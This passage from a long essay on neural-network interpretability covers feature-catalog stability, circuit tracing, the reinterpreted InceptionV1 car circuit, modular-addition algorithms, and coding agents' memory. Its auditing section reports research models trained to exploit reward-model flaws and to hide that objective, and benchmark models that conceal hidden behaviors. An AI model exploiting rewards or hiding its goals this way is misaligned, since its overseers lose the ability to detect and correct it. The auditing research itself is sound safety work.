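Gerasimov and colleagues got more encouraging results with GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each, and a feature from one autoencoder reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. It is not surprising that agreement was higher than in the Llama result, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that rebuild the activity, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller catalogs agree more.

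The features that rarely reappeared also mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing them did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. They responded mostly to surface details such as fragments of words. As a group, they covered roughly the same region of the network's activity every time, but divided it up differently. Two surveyors could similarly map one field accurately using grids at different angles, and no square on one map would match a square on the other.

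This makes the instability less worrying for anyone who wants a general picture of the network, but it offers less reassurance about safety. The unstable features were also active less often, and a feature with little average effect could still matter a lot when it does activate.

The number of features also matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger sparse autoencoders get closer to one correct list, a complete set of features that can't be divided further. They moved features from larger sparse autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the approximation, so the smaller catalog had been missing something. Others repeated or combined features it already had.

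A small catalog for three colors and three shapes might have six features, one for each color and one for each shape. A larger catalog might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one feature has to be active at a time. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the features of the first and found that a feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They concluded that the size of a catalog is a subjective choice that depends on the task.

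Label scores don't help much with this choice. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features closely matched those of the large run, and with 50 million, 29% did. The approximation was already close to that of the large run at 5 million, and label scores did not rise consistently with more data. Training on unusually varied data improved label scores in 79% of comparisons but made the approximation worse. Choosing the catalog with the highest label scores may therefore give a less accurate description of the network.

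Programmers who disagree about the library's Monday line are at least looking at the same line, whereas researchers with different feature catalogs may have no features in common.

### Drawing a circuit diagram

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic makes attribution graphs. The researchers first train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the layers' output instead of reproducing their input. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

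Someone then chooses a prompt. In one example, the text is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The software calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

A = a × w

Here a is the first feature's activity on this prompt, and w is the strength of the connection between the two features. If a is 3 and w is 0.5, the first feature contributes 1.5 to the second feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives.

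Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the software removes those with little influence on the output. With the usual settings, this leaves about a tenth of the features and other nodes, and the graph explains 20% less of the behavior. It may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers explore the graph on a screen, group similar features and name the groups. In the final diagram, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for saying the word's first letter, and these lead to one named "say DAG".

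Researchers choose the prompt, how many connections to remove, and how to group and name the features. The diagram shows the groups and their names, but not the other groupings they considered or the prompts whose graphs they could not interpret. The paper's appendix gives the settings for removing connections.

Ameisen and colleagues' method takes the model's attention pattern as given and does not explain it. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws information from. "National" has hardly any influence in the diagram, and they suspect this is because it mainly affects attention. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced circuit tracing with attention in April 2026, so this gap may be getting smaller.

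The substitute is also imperfect. For a smaller model, it predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts, from which the researchers had excluded the easiest. When they study one prompt, they add a correction for each error so that the outputs match exactly, but nobody can trace where these corrections come from. The corrected substitute may still reach its answer differently from the model, so the researchers change a feature's activity in the real model and check whether the effects match the graph. The effects have usually matched. This is a fair test of Naur's third ability, but only for that prompt.

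### Reading weights like a program

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, unlike source code, which applies to every input. Anthropic's researchers would also like to read a network's weights directly, but Olah and colleagues say they took up attribution graphs mainly to avoid the problem of interference weights.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) describes an example of this problem. Three Anthropic researchers trained a language model with one layer and 2.9 million weights. They then rewrote it as direct connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs, which produced about 331 million "virtual weights". Each virtual weight gives the direct effect of one item on another and should be readable as a statement, such as "after IN, E is more likely".

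The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output favors "utions". The researchers found that "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The model still predicts "E" because other connections outweigh it.

The "utions" weight seems to be a side effect of squeezing hundreds of millions of connections through a space of only 256 dimensions, where training cannot set each connection separately. Unlike the library's Monday line, it has no purpose, but its large size would encourage people to waste time looking for one.

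Some large weights are informative. For a feature that detected Chinese text, the largest weights favored Chinese punctuation and the beginnings of Chinese characters. To tell informative weights from misleading ones, the researchers measured how much each weight changes the output and, for a sample, whether removing it makes the predictions better or worse. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output increased the model's prediction error by only about 0.01, compared with a total of about 3.3.

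That still leaves about 100 million weights. Nearly half of the sampled weights helped the model on average. Even by a stricter count, tens of millions of weights were helpful, far more than the original model had in total. Removing interference was therefore not enough to make this tiny network readable. The researchers think the answer is to find better units than their features.

One candidate is parameter decomposition, which divides up a model's weights instead of its activity. Goodfire, an interpretability company, expects it to avoid feature splitting, in which one feature in a small catalog becomes several in a larger one. But according to Transformer Circuits Thread, similar interference will appear in these decompositions.

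### The cost of a complete catalog

Enumerative safety needs a complete catalog, because it depends on checking every feature for danger. Anthropic's largest in 2024, for Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million features. If a person spent one minute on each, working 2,000 hours a year, the job would take

34,000,000 ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 283 years.

*Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (Willison, 2024) describes the 16 million patterns that OpenAI extracted from GPT-4, for which the same calculation gives 133 years. A large company could hire 283 people and review the 34 million features from the first calculation in a year, so cost alone does not rule it out. But a minute per feature is only enough to glance at a few examples, not to test a label. Features that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, and 34 million features form about 578 trillion pairs.

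Automated labeling removes most of the human work. Paulo and Belrose had a model label all of the about 65,000 features in two sparse autoencoders, which would have taken one person more than half a year at a minute per feature. But if a quarter of the labels in a catalog of 34 million were as poor as the worst quarter of theirs, 8.5 million labels would be poor, and people would have to decide which of those to recheck.

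Labeling features also can't show which ones are missing from the catalog. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. A tenth autoencoder would probably have contained more new features. Combining many runs would make the catalog longer, but nobody could tell from the catalog alone when it was complete.

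People who already know what they want to detect, and have examples of it, may not need a complete catalog. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's activity. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, probes identified the first letters of words better than the features of any sparse autoencoder did. Catalogs are more useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, and missing features do the most harm in that kind of search.

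### When the model changes or the maintainers leave

A catalog describes one particular set of weights. If a developer trains the model further or replaces it, the old labels may no longer be right, much as Lions's commentary on Unix covered only the Sixth Edition. Gerasimov and colleagues cite methods for matching features between different models, so some labels could carry over, but somebody would have to test them on the new model. On the other hand, the weights of a published model stay the same. A catalog of InceptionV1 is as accurate now as when its makers finished it, which is more than most software documentation can offer. (Whether newcomers can learn from such a catalog is a separate question, and researchers have tested it.)

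OpenAI launched Microscope in 2020 with images of every significant neuron in eight or nine vision models (the announcement gives both numbers). Every neuron had its own link, so if a researcher claimed that a neuron detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector, others could look at all three in seconds. OpenAI planned to add more models and techniques within months.

The images came from Lucid, a software library that ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists as archived and last changed in February 2023. Anyone who wanted to add a model to Microscope in the original way would first have to get this old software working. Gerstner and Schütze note that nobody has updated Neuroscope, a 2022 catalog of neurons in language models, for newer models, and it was not designed for the kind of neuron that many of those models have.

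Neuronpedia is in much better shape. Its maintainers made it open source in March 2025, released four terabytes of data at the same time, and have continued to announce new models and tools on its blog, most recently on October 15, 2026. If they left, others could copy the site and rerun the automated labeling to get new labels for the same features. But to find out why somebody had changed the labeling instructions or simplified the sample code, the new people would need the old newsletters or someone who had been there.

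## Can people who did not make these artifacts understand a network from them?

Outsiders have used records of neural networks to guess what activates a neuron, to search a model for a hidden objective, and to check whether the original researchers interpreted the network correctly. Guessing what activates a neuron is the easiest of these to measure, and most experiments on it predate 2025.

### Guessing what activates a neuron

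To picture what a neuron detects, researchers can start with random noise and adjust it until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. OpenAI's Microscope contained many images made this way. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues tested how much people learn from them. Participants saw such images for one InceptionV1 unit (a neuron and its copies, which detect the same thing elsewhere in the picture), then chose which of two ordinary photographs strongly activated the unit. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

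Other trials replaced the synthetic images with photographs that strongly activated the unit. Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs only as a baseline, but participants were more accurate with them (92%), as well as faster and more confident. With one example instead of several, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images. Both experts and laypeople did better with photographs.

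People who did not make a catalog can therefore learn something from it, and they may learn the most from plain examples. But picking the matching photograph needs only part of Naur's first ability. If every example contains a dog's snout, a participant can pick the photograph with the snout without knowing what the rest of the network does with it.

Later in 2021, Roland Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people could predict the effect of a change. Participants saw a photograph with a square patch covered in one of two places, and had to decide which patch changed the unit's activity more. Without any examples, they were right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 68%, and other kinds of example, including photographs, raised it to 66% or 67%. This task is closer to Naur's third ability, and the records helped much less with it.

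In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine vision models, using over 130,000 answers about 767 units. None of the models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, then almost ten years old, and the newest seemed harder.

People may learn more by practicing than by just looking. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, by solving puzzles without verbal explanations. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind the system's moves, though it is hard to tell how completely. Kuhn's physics students learned similarly, from problems rather than from the formula. But grandmasters already know chess very well, and nobody has comparable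 experience with the features of a language model.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an "auditing game" in which people had to find out what was wrong with a model they had not trained. The organizers had trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model, and three discovered its hidden objective.

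The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only prompt the model, so it is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they could also have learned a lot by searching the training data, which contained the invented documents. With only four teams and one model, luck may have mattered too.

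AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, allows a cleaner comparison. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that the model does not disclose when asked. An AI agent audits them and can repeat the search with different tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model. Some tools gave good results on their own but did not help once the agent had to choose when to use them and how to interpret the output. Group B, the second team in Naur's compiler story, had similar trouble with its documents.

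*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports more favorable results. Comparing each neuron in a finetuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors. Neurons used to detect harmful text generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. An AI agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, so this work shows that the neurons contain useful information but not that a human newcomer could extract it.

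Finding a planted behavior also requires much less understanding than a theory of the model. An auditor who notices the chocolate has found something worth investigating, even without understanding the rest of the network. And the organizers of these games know what there is to find, which nobody does when a company audits a real model.

The hand-built curve detector is a stricter test of understanding, but of a different group of people. When Cammarata, Olah and their colleagues described the curve circuits in full in 2021, they set the weights themselves, after studying these neurons for a long time. Their success shows little about whether somebody else could have done the same from their account. Collins found no laboratory that had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, and some of the scientists who failed were experts on lasers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable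 experiment here, though it would take few resources. Researchers could give the written account to a few programmers, hide the original weights, and compare the results.

### The car circuit

The best-documented case of people rereading a record also concerns InceptionV1. In 2019, Olah and Nick Cammarata found a neuron that detects cars, with windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, it fed into a set of neurons that mainly responded to dogs, rather than into another car detector as they might have expected.

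They took this for a way of saving neurons. Suppose that a car gives each of three dog neurons an activity of 1, while any one breed of dog gives one of them 2 and the others 0. A later neuron could add up the three and subtract 2:

car: max(0, 1 + 1 + 1 − 2) = 1

dog: max(0, 2 + 0 + 0 − 2) = 0

The later neuron would then detect cars, although no neuron in the previous layer was reserved for them. This would work as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues presented the circuit as evidence of superposition.

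Many people came to accept that explanation. Elhage and colleagues built their toy models around it in 2022. The popular essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* presented a related example, the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as the kind of puzzle that superposition had solved. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) names *Zoom In* and several later studies of language models among the works that led researchers to give up on individual neurons. The car circuit was therefore only one early part of the case for superposition.

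In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and Olah had misread the circuit. He says no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons, so the network was not storing "car" there for later use. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. If he is right, the published connections were real, but he and Olah misunderstood what they were for.

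He had been among the first to describe what he now considers the better explanation, in what he calls a "forgotten subsection" of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he coauthored. The idea, which he calls "recursive generalization", is that during training a neuron branches out from what it already detects to something closely related. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think it detected two unrelated things.

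Under superposition, things share a neuron mostly by accident, so a reader can infer little about the others from one of them. Under recursive generalization, they share it for a reason, but that reason lies in the neuron's history, much as the reason for the library's Monday line lay in a slot in the door. Feature catalogs usually describe a network at the end of training. To add the history, researchers need copies from earlier in training, which many developers do not release.

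### Cammarata's figures and his critics

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* also examines the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the network's architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the network's size or training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

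He reports a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts the two signs separately, as "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

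The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard all changed in between. Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on how weak an activation he counts and on what he regards as one thing. He also shows how a tool can make a neuron appear to have several jobs. One neuron that responds to the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs as well, because the tool looked only at the preceding words. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

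Cammarata labels the essay a "working hypothesis", but some of its readers were less cautious. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) summarizes the reaction. One researcher called the essay a major moment in the history of science. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the field significantly. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter remained an open question.

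Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. A newcomer could describe the main job of 90% of the functions in a million-line program and still be unable to explain why it charges a customer €48, because that requires knowing how the functions work together. Labels for neurons are a similar starting point, and Hilton was talking about everything that remains to be understood after that.

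Cammarata's claim about architecture is harder to reconcile with the experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found no newer vision model easier to interpret than InceptionV1. They did not test his improved version, and he concentrated on the layer where the original had been at its worst, so both results may be correct. But Cammarata has studied such neurons for years, and what is easy for him to interpret may not be easy for others. He has put the improved network online for anyone to browse, so researchers could repeat Borowski's experiment on it with people who have never seen it.

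His new account of the cat-and-car neuron needs a similar check. According to Newsroom America, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars. That is plausible, but people are good at finding a resemblance between two pictures after the fact, and *Zoom In* reported that the neuron also responds to cat legs. Researchers could test his account by showing the network a plain V, and then V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars.

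### Looking at the neurons again

Several groups had the same idea at about the same time. Months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a language model's activity with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. By November, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) had cited Cammarata's proposal as a reason to study neurons and their circuits without an autoencoder.

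Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely as the next word. A catalog that lists only what activates the neuron makes the two look unrelated, and the neuron's automated description does not mention the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

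Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. In one test, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of the model selected for each token and set the others to zero, which increased the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) objects in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the paper's figures all come from a single model.

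inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% and tested 23 open models. In all four families of conventional design, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Google's Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has so many more. For a person who wants to follow one prediction from start to finish, the number of neurons matters more than the share. Nor does a small number guarantee that each neuron makes sense.

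Superposition may also occur in some parts of a model but not others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a language model's layers use to pass information to one another. The need to save space is much greater there than among the neurons, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, sparse autoencoders may still be useful for the residual stream, even if researchers can read the neurons directly.

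The question is still open. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) points out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models and that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each rival explanation contributes in a trained model.

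### The missing curve detectors

Curve detectors were the best-studied neurons in InceptionV1, yet the record of them was incomplete. The original account, *Curve Detectors*, states that they "collectively span all orientations". Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and tested their features with artificial curves at many angles, as the original researchers had tested the neurons. Some features matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at angles in the gaps between those the neurons covered.

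Gorton also looked at a neuron that responds to curves in two very different directions. The autoencoder split it into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both directions. When Gorton trained new autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened. Gorton took this as a sign that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder.

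However, some of the new curve detectors may be useful descriptions of how the old ones work together, rather than separate parts that the first researchers overlooked. A curve halfway between two detectors' preferred angles activates both of them a little. Since the penalty is higher for two active features than for one, training favors creating a new feature for the angle in between, just as it favored absorbing "starts with S" into "short" in the autoencoder for Gemma. Either way, anyone who treated the list of curve neurons as a complete account would have missed how the network represents some angles.

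Gorton used a version of InceptionV1 that someone had converted to a newer software library. Gorton compared it with the original and found small differences in one step that significantly changed the network's behavior. Without that comparison, Gorton could have corrected the record of the original network using results from one that behaved differently. Gorton also thanks Olah for discussions and feedback, so the work does not test what a stranger could do with the documents alone.

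### Two ways to add on a clock face

For a network small enough to study completely, we might expect researchers to agree. One popular example is a network that learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add in this way with 113 numbers instead of 12. They found that it places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle

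θₐ = 2πka/113

where k is a whole number, and the network uses several values of k at once. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, with the help of the identity

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

and a similar one for the sine. Researchers later named this the Clock algorithm.

In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the design or the starting weights can lead a network to a different method, which they called the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead of multiplying:

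½(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) = cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) · cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2)

On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 o'clock, the right answer. For 11 and 3, the midpoint lies toward 1, and doubling that also gives 2. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the center of the clock, which has no direction. In such cases, a network that uses this method has to rely on circles with other values of k.

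Researchers can use this weakness to tell the two methods apart. The distance between the two numbers should affect how strongly a network favors the right answer if it uses the Pizza, but not if it uses the Clock. Some networks run both methods side by side, and others use more complicated ones. So Nanda's explanation was correct for the network he studied, but someone who applied it to a similar network without checking could have been wrong. In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that all of these methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

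The dispute was sharper for networks that combine permutations, such as two ways of shuffling five cards. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix (a table of numbers) and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same problem and reported in 2024 that the networks sort shuffles into sets, such as all those that move the top card to third place. They also discussed why two careful teams had arrived at different algorithms.

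Later that year, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed, and proposed an explanation that brought the two teams' explanations closer together. They also used it to prove how accurate a network must be at minimum. If an explanation captures what a network does, it should allow a shorter proof than trying every input. For the shuffles of five cards, their proof was three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. They could not obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

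That standard is demanding, and even the best account met it for no more than half of the networks. But these teams could build on one another's work because each explanation was precise enough for others to show where it was wrong. They could also train as many new networks as they liked, which would be very expensive for a large language model.

### More than one explanation

Perhaps there was never a single right answer to find. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation for simple logical functions. One such function, "A or B but not both", can be computed in at least two ways:

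(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

In experiments, looking inside a network often did not show which algorithm it used, even though the possible algorithms, which give the same results for every input, differ in their intermediate steps. Several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the network's internal activity equally well by the field's usual tests.

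Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be enough if it lets people predict and control what a network does. That seems right for Naur's first and third abilities. Two engineers can disagree about the best description of a circuit and still agree about what will happen if they switch off one of its neurons. The suggestion is less satisfactory for the second ability, because a network has no author who could settle a disagreement. If two programmers disagree about why the library's program sends no notices on Mondays, one of them is wrong, and the program's author could tell them which.

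An explanation can also fit nothing real. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because they tested many places in the brain without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several interpretability methods, not only automatic labeling, can likewise find plausible explanations in untrained networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. This would have helped with the car circuit, since anyone with the weights could have checked in 2020 whether a later neuron recovers the car or no neuron does.

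### Whether the records failed

People who relied on *Zoom In* got an accurate description of which neurons were connected but, if Cammarata is right, a wrong explanation of why, which then influenced research for years. Other findings have held up better. Gorton found more curve detectors without finding that any of the old ones detected something else, and the Clock algorithm still describes the network in which Nanda found it well. On this evidence, outsiders can trust a catalog or diagram's descriptions of connections and activity more than its explanations of their purpose.

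The records contained mistakes, but that alone does not make them failures, because they were specific enough for others to find the mistakes. Every correction described here also required going back to the network or training another like it. Outsiders can do that with InceptionV1 and OLMo, but not with Claude, because Anthropic does not release its weights. They therefore have no way to check most of what Claude's circuit diagrams show.

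It also matters who made the corrections. The researchers who revised one another's accounts of the shuffling networks are the clearest example of people improving on explanations they had not written, but Cammarata was revising his own work. He had looked at the circuit in 2019 and helped write the better explanation in 2021, yet he did not connect the two until 2026. Group B overlooked facilities that other people had described in the documentation, and it had been working on the compiler for a much shorter time. If an original researcher can forget what is in the record, we can hardly expect a newcomer to know which subsection matters.

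## Can an AI system hold the theory of a program or a network?

Naur defined a theory as knowledge that a person has. But if an AI system can explain a program, justify its parts and change it well on request, an organization loses less when its human experts leave. The same would be true of a neural network if an AI system could read and explain its weights. Programmers disagree about whether current systems can do this for programs, and since November 2026 researchers have been arguing about whether they can do it for networks.

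### Who dug the path?

Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"*, argues that AI systems can't have theories at all. The argument relies on Ryle's comparison of a theory to a farmer's path. A farmer who has made a path can stroll along it, but making it took digging and hauling gravel. Similarly, someone who has a theory can move easily between its parts, but building it was a different kind of work. Dave says that language models train on the texts people produce after doing this work, and never do the work themselves. On this view, any appearance of a theory behind a model's answers about a program is an illusion.

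Ryle's comparison of building a theory to making a path explains how people come to have a theory. Whether they have one depends on what they can do with it, and people can walk along a path they didn't make. Ryle also gives little support to the idea that something more must lie behind the performance, since much of *The Concept of Mind* argues against treating intelligence as a hidden process behind what people do. A system would meet his standard if it kept answering new questions, corrected its own mistakes and made sound changes. A few good answers would not be enough, because they could be memorized. Anyone who insists on the word "person" in Naur's definition can still deny that the system has a theory, but that doesn't help a company decide whether to rely on it.

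Coding agents also do some of the investigating. They open files, run tests and see the results, and write throwaway probes like those Monperrus found in his logs.

Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, agrees with Naur that theories are important but thinks AI agents build them. Their logs show that they often guess how a system works, try to confirm the guess, and revise it. Goedecke does not believe that anything could debug a million-line program without a theory. But he allows that agents may be relying on similar programs in their training data, or on "local" theories that are good enough for one change but risky to pile on top of one another.

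His own experience suggests that these theories are often wrong or incomplete. He starts two or three agents at once, and about 80% of what they produce conflicts with his understanding of the system. Only about 10% ends up in the changes he proposes, so he still needs his own theory to decide what to reject. These are one developer's rough figures from around the time of GPT-5.4, and newer models may do better.

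### Starting again every session

Goedecke worries more about whether agents can keep a theory than whether they can build one. An agent that starts each session from nothing is always in the position of a new team reviving a dead program.

According to *CoReMem* (2026), two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now carry information about a project from one session to the next. Many projects also have a file of instructions for agents, but *CoReMem* cites research in which such files did not necessarily improve results and could raise costs.

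A small experiment in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) shows when a written record is necessary. A program had two interchangeable modules for logging users in. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. Without a record of the decision, agents called the choice a tie, guessed, and were wrong every time. When an earlier session had recorded the decision in one sentence, they were right every time. The result was the same for a leading model and a much smaller one, because even a more capable model can't recover a decision that left no trace.

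Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, had an agent work through earlier tasks from a project's history while a memory system recorded notes, then gave the agent a later task from the same project. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, its success rate was 35% without notes and 38% to 42% with notes from A-Mem, one of the memory systems, depending on which earlier tasks the agent had worked on.

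Memory also made the agent fail at some tasks it could do without memory, mainly because it reused what it remembered without checking whether that still applied. A programmer who remembers the rule about Mondays and keeps it after the library buys its scanning slot makes the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues also gave the agent complete records of its earlier work instead of notes. It needed between 113 and 142 steps per task, compared with 185 without any history, though it had to read far more text. They attribute the reduction to information about how the agent had reached its earlier solutions, which the notes tended to leave out. That a summary omits part of a theory fits Naur's view, but the complete records restored some of what the notes had lost, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can express a theory.

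The structure of the code can't replace such records. In *Stratum*, Sehgal (2026) examined 752 bug fixes, half of which changed no more than two files. Of the pairs of files that programmers changed together, 47% had no connection through the code's imports or tests. An agent that follows only those connections would miss many of the files that programmers change together.

### When agents keep changing their own code

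Naur's third ability, fitting new demands into an existing design, matters most over many changes. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), Orlanski, Roy and colleagues tested this with 36 programming problems divided into a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent gets a new requirement and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files and later adds other languages. An agent that builds rules for Python into every part of the tool has to rewrite much of it when the next language is added.

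The researchers measured how far complexity collects in a few large functions, which they call structural erosion. They gave each function a "mass",

m = C × √L

where C is roughly the number of separate paths through the function and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with C above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 2 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have 2 × 5 = 10 each, or 100 together. Erosion is 200/300, or 67%. If an agent puts every new feature into the large function, erosion increases even if the program works perfectly.

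Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and redundant code increased in about as many. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at only 14.8% of the stages. This is a strict standard, because an early mistake counts against every later stage, but the figure rose to only 28.1% when the researchers ignored the tests from earlier stages. Asking the agents for good code made their early code cleaner but did not slow the decline.

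This resembles what happened to group A's compiler, which later programmers buried under shapeless additions. Code in 473 open-source Python projects was about half as eroded as the agents' code, and it deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts. But people who maintain such projects remember their earlier work, while these agents had only the code, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the problem was a poor theory or the lack of any memory. Orlanski and colleagues also tested models only up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger ones have since appeared.

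### Naming a game from 17,253 numbers

Program code has names and comments, whereas a network has only weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2, 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can read those weights. They trained small networks to play simple versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, then gave Astra the 17,253 weights of one network at a time as text and asked which game that network played. Astra named all four games correctly, though it could not run code or use a calculator. The researchers use the term "weight-space programming" for reading and writing weights by reasoning about them instead of by training.

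In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026), Goedecke points out that the prompt gave a good deal away. The game board is a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and the network receives five numbers for each cell, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". The first layer has 32 neurons, so the number of weights connected directly to a labeled cell is

10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000

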